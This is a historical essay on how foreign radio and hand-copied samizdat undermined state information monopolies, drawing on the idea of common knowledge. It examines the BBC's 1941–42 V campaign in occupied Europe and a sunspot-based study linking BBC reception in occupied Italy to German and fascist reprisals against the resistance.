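# Foreign broadcasting and samizdat against state information monopolies

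## What an information monopoly withholds and what an outside channel can supply

An information monopoly exists where one authority controls every legal means of reaching a country's public, including the press, broadcasting stations, telephones and computer networks. Nazi Germany held one over its own people and the countries it occupied, the communist governments of Eastern Europe held theirs for some forty years, and North Korea's government holds one today. People have got around these monopolies in two main ways. From outside, foreign stations have broadcast across the border and smugglers have carried in recordings. Inside the country, readers have copied forbidden texts and passed them on, a practice Soviet citizens called samizdat, or "self-publishing".

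The cases run from the BBC's V campaign in occupied Europe in 1941 to a call for protest that reached Iran from abroad in January 2026. They also include the Italian resistance, the Hungarian uprising of 1956, Soviet and Polish dissent, the East German protests of 1989 and the trade in smuggled films in North Korea. Not all of these governments fell, and a broadcast was never the only pressure on them. The governments kept more than news from people, and what a channel could contribute depended on what they withheld.

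### How a government keeps its monopoly

An authority that licenses every press and transmitter can silence one by refusing it a licence. *Unlicensed Broadcasts*, a 1937 newspaper report in Papers Past, describes a decree by Hitler that made unlicensed broadcasting punishable by penal servitude, and by death if the broadcast was hostile to the Nazis. Hitler issued it in response to a secret "German liberty transmitter", which a Nazi station near Berlin tried to drown out every night.

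The state uses censorship to control what permitted outlets publish. In China around 2011, the government left much of this work to websites, which it could fine or shut down. Individual sites employed up to 1,000 censors each, according to King, Pan and Roberts (2013) in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*.

A government can also limit what receivers pick up. The Nazis promoted a cheap "People's Receiver" whose limited range put foreign broadcasts out of reach. A stricter method is to fix every legal set to state stations and outlaw all other sets. North Korea bans all unsanctioned radios, televisions, phones and computers (Human Rights Watch, *World Report 2026*).

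Many Germans owned better sets than the People's Receiver, so the government used criminal law to deter them from listening to foreign stations. The *Decree on Extraordinary Radio Measures* (1939), reprinted in the online collection German History in Documents and Images, made it a crime to listen to these stations on purpose. The Gestapo, the secret police, made more than 2,200 arrests in the first ten months, roughly one for every 5,500 of the country's more than 12 million radios. The police depended heavily on informers to find offenders, and the decree probably worked less by catching listeners than by making them wary of their neighbours.

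Jamming means transmitting noise on a station's frequency so that listeners cannot make it out. The Soviet Union started jamming the Voice of America, the US government's foreign station, in February 1948 and the BBC that April. It stopped in 1963, resumed in August 1968 when Warsaw Pact troops invaded Czechoslovakia, and stopped again in 1973. It jammed Radio Liberty, an American station that reported Soviet domestic news to Soviet listeners, without a break from March 1953 to November 1988.

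*Trends in Listening to Western Broadcasters in the USSR*, by the audience researcher R. Eugene Parta for the Hoover Institution, reports that jamming cost considerably more than the broadcasts. Jamming reduced listening but did not stop it, and Western stations still reached about a quarter of Soviet adults in an average week during the 1980s. In a survey from early in that decade, 51% of listeners said they tuned in less often than they had before August 1980, when Radio Liberty was the only station being jammed. When the jamming of Radio Liberty stopped, its weekly reach rose from 10% in 1988 to 16.8% in the second half of 1989.

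### Private and common knowledge

An information monopoly keeps facts from people, such as a massacre in another province or a strike in the next town. It also keeps them from learning that others know those facts and are angry about them. And it denies people who know others share their anger any public way to agree on a time and place to act.

People's ignorance of each other's opinions can protect a government that hardly anyone supports. The economist Timur Kuran argued this about Eastern Europe in *Now out of Never* (1991). By hiding their dislike of their rulers, people misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of a successful uprising. Governments that people privately despised looked invincible, but opposition could grow explosively if enough people lost their fear.

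Private knowledge is what a person knows without knowing whether others know it. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the difference with a class whose teacher will be late. Each student may have heard this separately and may think that nobody else has. Once one of them says it aloud in the room, every student knows that the others know it too.

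Suppose ten people all detest their government. Each will join a protest if she expects at least five of the others to join, and will otherwise stay home. All ten have kept their opinions to themselves, so each thinks she may be the only one who detests the government. Each therefore expects nobody else to protest, and all ten stay home.

Now a foreign station truthfully reports that all ten are aggrieved. All ten hear it, each alone with the volume down. Anna learns that Ben and the other eight share her anger, but she does not know whether Ben was listening. If he missed the programme, he still thinks he is alone in his anger and will not come. Unless Anna has reason to believe that at least five of the others heard it, she cannot expect five of them in the street. The other nine are in the same position, so all ten stay at home even though each knows that the others are aggrieved.

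It hardly helps if Anna then learns privately that the other nine were all listening, because she still doesn't know what Ben expects. For all she can tell, Ben believes that nobody else heard the broadcast, and she has just worked out that a person who believes this does not go. If each of the ten privately learns the same thing, everyone knows that everyone heard, but still nobody has a good reason to go. Another secret of this kind ("Ben knows that I was listening") only moves the doubt up a level.

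Suppose ten people share a grievance, but none will protest alone. They need a signal that each knows the others have received. If a loudspeaker in the market square reports the grievance at noon while all ten stand under it, each sees the others hear the report and knows that they have seen the same. If it adds that people will gather on the bridge at six tomorrow, each can expect the other nine to come, and all ten can go. They might still all stay home if each expects the rest to lose their nerve. Common knowledge of the grievance makes the protest possible, and the announced time and place let everyone expect the same gathering.

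In *Elevating Common Knowledge* (2015), the political scientist Michael Chwe describes a larger version of the problem, in which millions of people would join a march, but only if a million others did. Chwe also reports a field test of the idea in a village in Oaxaca, Mexico, where the researcher Eric Arias arranged for people to hear a radio drama against violence towards women. Attitudes changed significantly among people who heard it over the village loudspeaker or at a community meeting, but not among those who heard it at home on a CD. The loudspeaker's reach depended on the hills rather than on random assignment, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The villagers also did not risk prison by listening.

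*Are Protests Games of Strategic Complements or Substitutes?* reports a field experiment in Hong Kong that found the opposite effect. A day before a planned protest, Cantoni, Yang and colleagues told some university students how many of their fellow students planned to attend. Those who learned that turnout would be higher than they had thought became less likely to go, presumably because the protest could manage without them. The example assumes instead that its ten people are more likely to go when they expect others to. That assumption seems safer when nobody knows whether anyone will come than when a march is going ahead anyway, but real crowds contain both kinds of people.

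Governments have often punished people more severely for spreading forbidden information than for receiving it, as though the links between citizens were the greater danger. The German decree of 1939 set penal servitude for listening to foreign broadcasts but allowed the death penalty for spreading what one had heard. In North Korea, distributing foreign media can bring a death sentence, while two people reportedly arrested in 2025 for watching South Korean shows faced up to five years of forced labour, according to Human Rights Watch. The distinction does not always hold. Civicus Monitor's *North Korea* (2026) reports executions of students for watching foreign videos.

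The Chinese evidence is more systematic. King and colleagues downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011 before censors could remove them, then checked repeatedly to see which had disappeared. Censors targeted posts tied to events that might bring people together to act, including posts that supported the government. Harsh criticism of the state and its leaders did not make removal more likely. The study covers only what censors removed by hand after publication, so it leaves out what automatic filters blocked and what people were too cautious to write. It is also evidence of what officials feared in 2011, which may have changed since.

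Governments use common knowledge too. North Korean authorities often publicly tried people who had seen or shared forbidden material, and in a few cases had them shot, according to UN human rights office interviews reported by The Korea Times (2025). Everyone at such a trial learns the penalty and knows that their neighbours there have learned it too.

### Broadcasts from outside and texts copied by hand

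An outside channel is a broadcast, recording or connection that originates beyond the authority's reach. *Freedom Over the Airwaves* (Semelin, 2017), a history of Western radio in the Soviet bloc, sorts the stations by whom they spoke for. The Voice of America and the BBC represented their own countries and addressed the whole world. Radio Free Europe and Radio Liberty were surrogate broadcasters, reporting a country's own news to its people as a free domestic station would. Vatican Radio spoke for a church.

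Foreign radio reaches many people at once, and it can announce a time and place as easily as it can report a fact. But short-wave reception was poor even without jamming, and station staff often knew little about the countries they broadcast to. The stations' sponsors also had their own interests. The CIA created Radio Free Europe and Radio Liberty, and Semelin faults the Voice of America for condemning communist abuses while passing over abuses in Chile, which the US government favoured.

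Anna's difficulty is that people listen alone, but a widespread habit of listening can ease it. When Semelin visited Poland in 1985, almost all the opponents of the regime he met listened regularly to Western radio. Where listening is that widespread and people know it, a broadcast works almost like the loudspeaker in the square, because listeners can assume that many others heard it too.

Hand-copied texts have nearly the reverse properties. Someone who receives a forbidden typescript from a friend knows that the friend has it too, and the same is true when they pass it on. Each exchange therefore creates common knowledge between two people, though nobody can see how long the chain is. University of Toronto Libraries' *About Samizdat* describes how this worked for a Moscow human rights bulletin. Readers retyped each issue for their friends, usually with carbon paper. Anyone with news for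 the editors gave it to the person who had supplied their copy, because the editors could not safely print their names and addresses.

Copying samizdat is slow, each retyping can introduce mistakes, and one arrest can cut off everybody further down the chain. It also mobilizes few people. Eight Soviet dissidents took part in the August 1968 protest in Red Square against the invasion of Czechoslovakia. Activists later overcame some of these limits by smuggling texts to foreign stations, which broadcast them back to the whole country. Smuggled films and USB drives partly resemble both foreign broadcasting and samizdat, since they come from abroad but pass from hand to hand.

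### Counting a hidden audience

Radio Liberty's researchers questioned Soviet travellers because nobody could run an ordinary poll of the station's listeners. Parta writes in the Hoover Institution's *Measuring the Audience to Western Broadcasters in the USSR* that Soviet officials would have regarded such a poll as little short of espionage. At the Brussels World Fair of 1958, the researchers contacted over 300 Soviet citizens and found 65 who listened. SAAOR, the research unit of Radio Free Europe and Radio Liberty, collected more than 50,000 interviews through independent institutes between 1972 and 1990. Many travellers were reluctant to sit for a formal interview, so for years the interviewer led a general conversation about the media and filled in the questionnaire afterwards, as Parta explains in the Hoover Institution's *SAAOR Survey Methodology*.

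Travellers were more often male, urban and educated than Soviet citizens in general, and about a quarter belonged to the Communist Party, against 9% of adults. Weighting can correct for such differences. The simplest version would count each Party member's answer as 0.36 of an answer (9 divided by 25) and each non-member's as about 1.21 (91 divided by 75). SAAOR used a more elaborate computer simulation from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

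Weighting could not correct for the state's screening of travellers for loyalty. An engineer allowed to travel had to represent all the engineers who were not, and might well deny listening to Radio Liberty, which would lower the estimates. SAAOR also surveyed over 25,000 legal emigrants, most of them Jewish. They could speak more freely, but people who chose to leave may have listened more than those who stayed. SAAOR used their answers to study listening habits and check the travellers' accounts, but not to estimate audience size. According to Parta, who took part in this research, surveys in Russia after 1991 confirmed that listening had been widespread.

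The main witnesses to conditions in North Korea are people who have fled. The UN's 2025 ten-year review draws on more than 300 interviews with them, according to the BBC's *North Korea executing more people for sharing foreign films and TV*. These people had a reason and the means to leave, and their first-hand knowledge ends on the day they left. Their testimony is good evidence that a practice exists but much weaker evidence of how common it is.

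A weekly reach of 25% means that a quarter of adults tuned in during the week. Even an exact count of listeners would not measure how many of them thought their neighbours were listening too. To find that out, historians have to look at what people said to each other and what they did.

### The same question under AI control

If AI systems came to run every domestic channel in a country, foreign broadcasts and hand-copied texts may not still be able to tell people what others know and help them act together. If a human government owns the systems and uses them to censor, watch and persuade, protests might still sway the rulers, and there would probably still be foreign countries to broadcast from. If no human controls the systems, it is uncertain whether protests could influence them or whether any place would remain beyond their reach.

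## The BBC's V campaign in occupied Europe, 1941–1942

In January 1941 a BBC broadcaster in London asked Belgians to adopt the letter V as a sign of resistance to the German occupation. Within months people were chalking it on walls in several countries, and the BBC built a campaign around it that lasted until May 1942. Many people in occupied Europe turned to London for news, but most listened at home, so they could hear the news without knowing who else had heard it. The V gave them a way to show each other that they had.

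### A test on New Year's Day

By late 1940 the BBC had good reason to think that the French were listening. *The War of Words* (Briggs, 1970), an archival history of the wartime BBC, counts 82 letters from France in September, 23 of them from the occupied zone. In October the Paris correspondent of the Spanish newspaper *Ya* described British news pouring through balconies and windows. When a household listened to London with the windows open, its neighbours learned that it was listening, and the household knew that they had.

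Marshal Pétain's government at Vichy, which ran the unoccupied south and collaborated with Germany, banned public listening to British broadcasts on 28 October. Offenders risked six days to six months in prison, a fine and the loss of their radio. People kept listening in private, and there were reports of a boom in short-wave sets in Clermont-Ferrand.

On 23 December, General de Gaulle, who led the Free French from London, made the first call for a collective demonstration in mainland France, according to the Musée de l'Ordre de la Libération's *Radio France libre*. His spokesman, Maurice Schumann, told listeners to stay at home between 2 and 3 p.m. on New Year's Day. Trumpess (2016) writes in *The BBC's Forgotten Wireless War* that the hour also helped the BBC gauge how many people were listening.

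De Gaulle's call to stay indoors was safe to follow, because police could hardly arrest people for being at home. But the empty streets were little evidence of how many people had obeyed him, since it was a winter holiday and many would have been at home anyway.

### A letter on a wall

On 14 January, Victor de Laveleye, a former Belgian justice minister who ran the BBC's programmes for Belgium, proposed the letter V as a clearer sign. It suited both of Belgium's main languages because it was the first letter of the French *victoire* (victory) and the Flemish *vrijheid* (freedom). People had been writing "RAF", for Britain's Royal Air Force. The National WWII Museum's *V for Victory* points out that a V needed only two strokes, so the writer was much less likely to be caught.

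De Laveleye was thinking only of Belgium, where people soon altered the posters of the VNV, a pro-German Flemish party, to read "VVV". But French people could hear the Belgian programme too. On 22 January the BBC received a letter from a Channel port in occupied France that described little Vs on all sides. In February a listener in Normandy wrote of going out to chalk Vs as soon as the Belgians adopted the sign. This letter is unusually good evidence because the writer connects a particular broadcast with a particular act.

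The BBC followed its listeners in taking up the V. Its French service devoted a programme to it on 22 March, and its Dutch service did the same on 9 April. The whole European Service joined the campaign in May. By then a letter from Marseilles had reported that no space was left without a V on the walls, pavements and doors.

Suppose Anna hears the broadcast and chalks a V on the baker's wall after dark. Ben, who has heard the same programme, sees it in the morning and can infer that somebody else in town listens to London and wants others to know it. Everybody in the bread queue can see the mark and see the others looking at it. People without a radio soon learn from their friends what it means. It is then close to common knowledge that some people in town listen to London and oppose the Germans.

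Anna can chalk a V in a few seconds without the police knowing whom to arrest. But this anonymity also keeps Ben from knowing whom to trust or how many people are behind the marks, since one person can chalk fifty doors in a night. Because a V is so quick to draw and hard to trace, it is poor evidence that the writer would join a strike or hide a weapon. In a letter that reached the BBC on 2 May, a correspondent in unoccupied France wrote that many people there spoke of revolt but had no weapons and could only go on chalking Vs and the Cross of Lorraine, the Free French emblem.

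### "Colonel Britton" and the V army

Douglas Ritchie, an assistant news editor in the European Service, wanted to go much further. In a paper of 4 May he wrote that when the government gave the word, "the BBC will cause riots and destruction in every city in Europe". He became chairman of a V Committee, which first met on 26 May. Its first aim was to make listeners feel they belonged to a great army. It also hoped to lower the morale of German garrisons and cause Germany economic trouble.

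On 6 June Ritchie began to broadcast in English as "Colonel Britton", a mysterious officer who answered letters from occupied countries. The BBC kept Ritchie's identity secret until June 1945, when newspapers reported it in articles such as *Colonel Britton*. Few people on the continent could follow him in English. Critics inside the BBC estimated that 9% of the Dutch, 8% of Norwegians and 1.5% of the French spoke the language. Broadcasters in other languages therefore had to pass on his suggestions.

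The committee added a sound to the sign, using the rhythm of V in Morse code. Its three short signals and one long one match the opening of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, a likeness that Ritchie's colleague John Rayner noticed, according to *The V campaign* (Boyle, 2016). From 28 June the European Service played the rhythm on drums between programmes. The Académie de Versailles excerpts the memoir of a French broadcaster who sang over Beethoven's theme, telling listeners to keep resisting and to put Vs on walls and pavements.

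Listeners could produce the rhythm almost anywhere. The BBC suggested that teachers clap it to call a class to order and that blacksmiths hammer it out. Time's July 1941 article *Frivolous V* adds knocking on doors, calling waiters and blowing car horns. It also reports that Britton told people to set stopped clocks at five past eleven, when the hands form a V. A knock was even harder to prosecute than a chalk mark, since anyone could say it was only a knock. Knocking also let two people recognise each other face to face, unlike an anonymous mark on a wall.

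Ritchie first planned a demonstration in Paris for 14 July, the French national holiday. The Ministry of Information, de Gaulle and some of the other Allied governments in exile disliked the idea. Ritchie had to cancel it and instead planned a Europe-wide event for 20 July.

At midnight, as that day began, Britton announced the mobilisation of the "V army". He read a message from Churchill calling the V a symbol of the occupied peoples' unconquerable will and a portent of the Nazis' fate. In the broadcast, which the Auckland Star printed in *Silent Warfare* (1941), Britton told listeners that millions of new Vs would appear within minutes and that they might hear distant bugles or a train whistle sounding the rhythm. He asked them to put up their own Vs and tap the rhythm so that their comrades and the Germans would hear it. He promised that the army would one day leave the Germans powerless,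 but said that for now it should "wait for word".

Like the loudspeaker in the market square, the announcement gave every listener the same instruction for the same night. Listeners could check the walls the next morning to see whether others had followed it. Ritchie had set a date, but he was still asking them only to make more Vs.

### How the Germans answered

The authorities in France first responded with punishment. In March an American correspondent at Vichy reported that the Germans had severely punished the town of Moulins for its many anti-German inscriptions. On 1 April German-controlled Radio Paris threatened to prosecute people who wrote on walls. Four days later *Le Petit Parisien* announced that property owners, concierges and others had received 6,200 notices holding them responsible for the graffiti. The police might never find the people who wrote it, but they could identify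 the owners and concierges, who would watch the walls for fear of punishment.

*Time* reported that 6,000 people in France had been arrested for distributing paper Vs. That figure is close to the number of notices, so warnings may have been misreported as arrests before the story reached New York.

In July Joseph Goebbels, the German propaganda minister, claimed the letter V for Germany. German-controlled stations in Oslo and Hilversum began to use Beethoven's opening bars in their station signals. On 17 July the radio commentator Hans Fritzsche presented V as standing for "Viktoria", supposedly an old German victory cry, and called it a sign of Europe's unity against Bolshevism. The Germans hung a huge V on the Eiffel Tower and put another on the Palais Bourbon, the French parliament building, as a photograph in the City of Paris' *Paris 1940-1944* shows. Banners in Dutch streets carried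 the message that V meant victory because Germany was winning for Europe on all fronts, according to the Anne Frank House's *V for Victory*.

The occupiers had begun to display the V on public buildings just before Britton's mobilisation on 20 July. Ben could no longer tell whether a V on the baker's wall had been put there by an opponent of the Germans or a supporter.

People responded by making their Vs more specific. Norwegians added "H 7" for their exiled king, Haakon VII, and elsewhere people added "RAF". Dutch opponents of the Germans wore white Vs, while German sympathisers wore orange ones. These additions restored the meaning, but they took longer to draw and were harder to explain away. In unoccupied France, a V still plainly meant support for Britain.

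Briggs concludes that the Germans skilfully neutralised the V sign, although confusion about its meaning lasted for weeks. That seems slightly overstated for Paris. In a diary entry of 25 July, reproduced by The Cine-Tourist, the writer Jean Guéhenno described a "battle of the Vs" in the city. Parisians mocked the German word and kept cutting Vs, Hs and Crosses of Lorraine out of métro tickets, which covered the pavements.

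The takeover also made it awkward to punish people for using the V. A German court in Poland acquitted a Warsaw resident accused of sticking one on a stranger's attaché case. In Norway, one day after Fritzsche had claimed the sign for Germany, the collaborationist government's propaganda minister, Gudbrand Lunde, denounced people for scribbling it.

The surest way to stop people listening to the BBC was to take away their radios. The Germans reportedly confiscated 500 sets in the small Czech town of Tábor during the campaign. In France the authorities banned the sale of sets in March 1943. In early 1944, well over a year after Britton had gone off the air, the Germans began confiscating radios there on a large scale, especially in areas where they expected an Allied landing.

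### What listeners risked in Guernsey

The German army occupied the Channel Islands, British territory close to the French coast, in 1940. In *The Guernsey Police and the V-for-victory campaign*, the archaeologist Gilly Carr writes that no archival evidence suggests the BBC meant to recruit the islanders. They heard the broadcasts anyway, and from early July 1941 they painted Vs on walls and street signs.

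At least five Guernsey policemen took part. Their superior had stopped them from enlisting in 1940, and they were frustrated at having no part in the war. One of them, Kingston Bailey, recalled spending a whole night putting up Vs all over the island and wrote that "we felt that we were part of his 'V' army". Another, Jack Harper, remembered feeling that Britton was speaking directly to them and that they were a link in a chain of underground forces across Europe. Both men wrote after the outcome of the war was known, but their accounts match what the V Committee hoped listeners would feel. Bailey's account also shows that a few people could cover an island with Vs in one night.

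Punishments for the V varied widely. Guernsey's civil leader reported some schoolboys to the Germans, who gave the boys sweets and a warning. Xavier de Guillebon and Winifred Green each spent several months in prison in Caen, France, and Roy Machon spent five months in a Munich prison for making V badges. Chalk marks were hard to trace unless a neighbour knew who had made them, and informers had given away all three of these prisoners.

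In 1942 the Germans caught the policemen in a more serious offence, taking food from German stores to give to hungry islanders. Britton had also encouraged this as a form of sabotage. At their trial they were told they could be shot. Shooting them would have gone against Hitler's wish for lenient treatment of the islanders, so the Germans pressed Guernsey's Royal Court to try them for stealing from civilian stores. The Germans then deported them, and the five men passed through 38 Nazi prisons and camps between them. The court had labelled them common thieves, and attempts to clear their names after the war failed.

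### Why British officials ended the campaign

British officials had foreseen the danger of reprisals before the V campaign began. In June 1940 the BBC's director-general, Frederick Ogilvie, proposed the motto "Every patriot a saboteur". Officials at a BBC meeting rejected it, fearing that the Germans would execute the best people before the time was right.

The same objection applied to Ritchie's army, because no military plan supported it. Army and navy officers expected a long war and knew that an early landing in Europe was impossible, so the "word" that Britton had told listeners to wait for was years away. The Special Operations Executive (SOE), the secret British organisation for sabotage abroad, had its own plans and did not want to share them with Ritchie. Listeners might therefore put themselves in danger for no military purpose, or even hinder trained agents.

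Giving one set of instructions to a whole continent was also a problem. Elizabeth Barker, a colleague of Ritchie's, warned in May 1941 that methods of resistance varied greatly between countries. She suggested starting with exercises suited to each country, then telling each what the others were doing. By autumn, guerrillas in Yugoslavia were already fighting, while Britton was offering fairly mild advice about working slowly.

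Some of the resistance to Ritchie was less principled. Whitehall departments were fighting over who should control propaganda to Europe. Boyle adds that officials worried that if they urged factory workers to slow down, militant British railway workers might slow down too.

A government committee limited Britton to a psychological role but let him announce a "go slow" campaign on 22 August. The BBC promoted it with the tortoise music from Saint-Saëns's *Carnival of the Animals* and named 15 September "Tortoise Day". The V Committee last met on 1 October. The Political Warfare Executive (PWE), a new body that directed propaganda to enemy and occupied countries, then took over. In December Ritchie complained that the PWE's regional directors were letting the campaign die. Briggs thinks he was right, though people above them ultimately made the decision.

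PWE ended Britton's series in May 1942. Brendan Bracken, the minister of information, confirmed to Parliament the following March that the talks had stopped about ten months earlier (Hansard, 1943). The BBC kept broadcasting to occupied Europe, and its coded messages to organised resistance groups suited military operations better than a general appeal to everyone with a radio did.

### Did it work?

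In 1941 Time reported a British claim that 100 million people in Europe were listening to V broadcasts, and took the German attempts to neutralise the campaign as the best measure of its success. Boyle likewise calls Goebbels's rival campaign a sure sign of success. The rival campaign shows that the Germans had noticed the Vs and thought them worth answering, but putting up banners took little effort, and Briggs believes the Germans were never as disturbed by British propaganda that summer as British analysts supposed.

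No one could count listeners in occupied Europe, so the figure of 100 million was at best a guess. Writers have also used estimates of the German audience loosely. Trumpess gives 15 million for Britton's first broadcast in 1941, while Boyle gives the same number for daily listeners at the end of the war.

The BBC relied heavily on letters. According to Mediapart, just over 1,000 reached London from France between July 1940 and August 1944, or about one for every 6,500 radios in the country in 1939. People who took the trouble to get a letter past the censors were probably among the BBC's keenest admirers, and their reports of Vs on every wall might have been exaggerated. But the BBC's opponents noticed the Vs too. Radio Paris would not have threatened graffiti writers, nor would Lunde have scolded Norwegians, if the signs had been rare. The evidence that Vs appeared widely is therefore good,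 but it does not show how many people drew them.

The case that the broadcasts led people to do more than this is much weaker. Sabotage increased across Europe in the summer and autumn of 1941, but SOE was responsible for some of it. Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union on 22 June also brought into the resistance many communists who had held back while the two countries were at peace. Briggs considers this so important that it makes the V campaign marginal to the history of the war.

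In an October 1941 review of its results, the BBC's analysts could not tell whether outbreaks of resistance in Czechoslovakia were spontaneous, timed by local leaders or prompted by radio from London or Moscow. They thought the campaign had had a serious influence in Croatia, but Briggs finds no support for this. Workers in Amsterdam held mass strikes in February 1941, before the BBC's Dutch service took up the V. Historians have found fewer expressions of anti-German feeling after the Germans crushed the strikes than in the ten months before.

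## BBC broadcasts and the resistance in Italy, 1943–1945

Sunspots made the BBC easier to hear in some months and parts of Italy than in others. Economists later used this variation to get much closer to isolating the broadcasts' effect than the BBC's analysts had with the V campaign in 1941. In *War of the Waves*, Gagliarducci, Onorato and colleagues (2020) found that German and fascist violence against the resistance rose when and where BBC reception improved. They also concluded, on weaker evidence, that the broadcasts helped armed groups coordinate but did little to persuade other Italians.

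### The partisans and Radio Londra

Allied troops landed in Sicily in July 1943 and held the south of Italy by the end of September. German forces then stopped them between Naples and Rome until the following spring, and again between Florence and Bologna from the summer of 1944 until April 1945. In the occupied part of the country, the Germans and Italian troops loyal to Mussolini fought the partisans, the armed resistance. Many early partisans were soldiers stranded far from home who had kept their weapons. About 200,000 people took part in the resistance in all, according to the American Economic Association's *Radio war* (2020). They fought in small brigades that received little direction from national leaders.

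Italians called the BBC's Italian service Radio Londra. It grew from 15 minutes a day in 1939 to four and a quarter hours after September 1943. Each programme opened with the letter V in Morse code. The service broadcast war news, attacks on fascist propaganda and advice for the resistance. In 1941 the penalty for listening was two months in jail, a fine of 1,000 lire and the loss of the radio.

The only figures on the BBC's Italian audience come from a survey that social scientists carried out for the Allied forces in Sicily in the autumn of 1943. They found that 61% of respondents listened to the BBC, on average 18 times a month. When asked which station was the most credible, 22% chose the BBC and 47% chose Radio Palermo, which the Allies ran from a former fascist station. But the Allies controlled Sicily, so respondents may have given the answers they thought the interviewers wanted.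 The survey is also a poor guide to the German-occupied north, where listening was still dangerous.

### What "The hen laid an egg" meant

After many of the news bulletins, the BBC read out "special messages" such as "My beard is blond" or "The hen laid an egg". Only a particular resistance group and its contacts in SOE, the British sabotage organisation, knew what each phrase meant. It might mean that an operation was going ahead, or that people or documents had arrived safely. Other messages concerned arms drops, targets to sabotage and areas that the Allies were about to attack. Gagliarducci and colleagues know of no evidence that the Germans deciphered the messages.

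Suppose Anna leads a brigade of twenty in the hills. She and her British contact have agreed that "The hen laid an egg" means an aircraft will drop rifles in a certain meadow that night. Thousands of people hear the phrase, perhaps including the Germans, but they don't know what it means. Only one member of the brigade needs a working radio, since that person can tell the others face to face. All twenty already know that everyone in the brigade opposes the Germans, so they need only a time and a place. If static drowns out the bulletin, nobody goes to the meadow and the brigade has no rifles for its next attack.

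A chalked V showed strangers that others shared their opinions. Coded messages could signal when to act, but only to people who already trusted each other.

### How sunspots changed reception

The Earth's curve blocked a straight path for radio signals from England to Italy, roughly 800 miles away, so the BBC relied on sky-wave propagation. A transmitter sends radio waves up to the ionosphere, a region of the upper atmosphere where the sun's energy has given atoms an electric charge. The ionosphere bends the waves back to the ground far away, and they may bounce up again for further hops.

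Sunspots alter the ionosphere, so the BBC's medium-wave signal was generally stronger in months with fewer sunspots. It was also generally stronger in months with longer nights. The size of the change depended on the distance from the transmitter, so a fall in sunspots might improve reception by three decibels in one town and by one in another. Neither the partisans nor the Germans could affect sunspots. The mountains that sheltered partisans also did not affect the strength of a sky-wave signal, although they would affect that of a local station.

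Nobody recorded how well each town received the BBC, so Gagliarducci and colleagues estimated it with modern software developed for the Voice of America, using the location, frequency and power of the British transmitters and the monthly sunspot counts. They estimated only medium-wave reception, because the most popular Italian sets could not receive short wave. They also limited the estimates to the hours between 9:30 and 11:30 pm, because the BBC broadcast to Italy on medium wave only at night.

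### Counting reprisals

No monthly record of partisan activity exists for each municipality either, so the economists used a substitute, the *Atlas of Nazi-Fascist Massacres*, in which Italian and German historians list more than 5,500 episodes of violence with about 23,000 victims. They counted the episodes linked to resistance, such as reprisals and round-ups. Their sample covers 5,873 municipalities, each from ten months before the liberation of its provincial capital until one month after. The average was 0.051 episodes per municipality per month, or about one every 20 months. Nearly two-thirds of the municipalities had none.

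It would be misleading simply to compare towns with good and bad reception. The far north was closest to England and heard the BBC best, but most of the partisan fighting took place further south, near the front. To deal with this, the economists estimated the equation

y_it = α + β·BBC_it + γ·X_it + ρ_i + δ_t + ε_it

y_it is the number of episodes in municipality i during month t, and BBC_it is the estimated signal, averaged over that month and the one before. The coefficient of interest, β, is the additional violence associated with one more decibel of signal. X_it stands for rain, cloud and temperature, α is a constant, and ε_it is the variation the equation does not explain. The municipality fixed effect, ρ_i, accounts for each town's usual level of violence, and the month fixed effect, δ_t, accounts for anything that raised or lowered violence everywhere that month.

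Suppose that from one month to the next the signal improves by three decibels in 100 towns and by one decibel in another 100. The first group has ten more episodes of violence than the month before, and the second has four more. Comparing the groups removes any rise they share, which an Allied offensive might explain. The first group gained two more decibels and six more episodes than the second, or three episodes per 100 towns for each decibel, so β is 0.03.

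Each extra decibel of signal went with an estimated 0.029 more episodes of violence per month, a little over half the average. The standard error was 0.008, so the result is very unlikely to be due to chance. A rise of one standard deviation (5.4 decibels, a measure of how much the signal typically varied) went with 0.157 more episodes per month. That is about three times the average, so violence would reach roughly four times its usual level. But the 5.4 decibels include the permanent gap between north and south and the seasonal swings that all towns shared. The fixed effects remove both, so the study relies on smaller differences in signal, though the increase for one decibel is still large.

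As a check, the economists repeated the analysis 1,000 times with signals calculated from sunspot counts between 1947 and 2017, which could not have influenced the war. They almost never found a link as strong as the one for the actual wartime signal.

After reception improved, episodes with civilian victims increased more than those with partisan victims. Partisans attacked and then hid, so German and fascist units often took revenge on unarmed villagers. British officials had worried about such reprisals when they restrained the V campaign.

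### Coordination or persuasion?

Gagliarducci and colleagues base their explanation largely on timing. Violence rose in the month when reception improved and in the month after, then returned to normal. Average reception over the previous two or four months made no difference. They argue that if the BBC had gradually persuaded people to join the resistance, a spell of good reception should have had a lasting effect.

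The link was also about two-thirds stronger around the time the provincial capital was liberated, when partisan attacks were probably most useful to the Allies. It was weaker in months when the Allies were bombing German-controlled infrastructure, perhaps because the BBC had warned partisans to stay away. When the economists added months when a town was far from the front, the link shrank and was no longer statistically significant. This fits their explanation, but it also means the main result depends on which months they included.

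If coded messages to brigades explain the rise in violence, the link should be much stronger where brigades operated, but the estimate was 0.030 there and 0.028 elsewhere. The economists count this difference as support because it is statistically significant, but it is tiny. The true difference may be larger, because the maps of partisan activity are undated and an attack in one municipality could provoke reprisals in the next.

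The economists also looked at violence unrelated to resistance, such as killings by retreating troops, and found no significant link with the BBC signal. However, a one-standard-deviation improvement in the signal went with an increase of about 2.1 times the average for unrelated violence, close to the 2.3 times for formal retaliation against partisan attacks. The main difference is that the estimate for unrelated violence is less certain. German troops may therefore have become more violent for some other reason in the places where reception improved.

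To test persuasion, the economists examined two sets of stations inside Italy that broadcast only propaganda: the fascist network EIAR and the stations that the Allies ran from liberated cities. They report no observable effects from either in their introduction, but their detailed results show small, borderline significant increases in violence with both. These signals varied less from month to month than the BBC's, which makes any effect harder to detect. More violence with EIAR would not necessarily mean more resistance, since a state's own radio can increase repression. In *Transmitting Terror*, a study of Stalin's Soviet Union, Mehmood, Prokhorskoy and Voth (2026) found roughly 40% more arrests where the radio signal was one standard deviation stronger.

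The strength of the BBC's wartime signal did not predict how municipalities voted in 1946, in Italy's first national election after the war, but this test was unlikely to detect an effect. For the Communists, who won 17% of the vote in the average municipality, the estimate is consistent with anything from a loss of five percentage points per decibel to a gain of nearly six. Listeners turned against the Germans by the BBC could also have voted Communist, Socialist or Christian Democrat.

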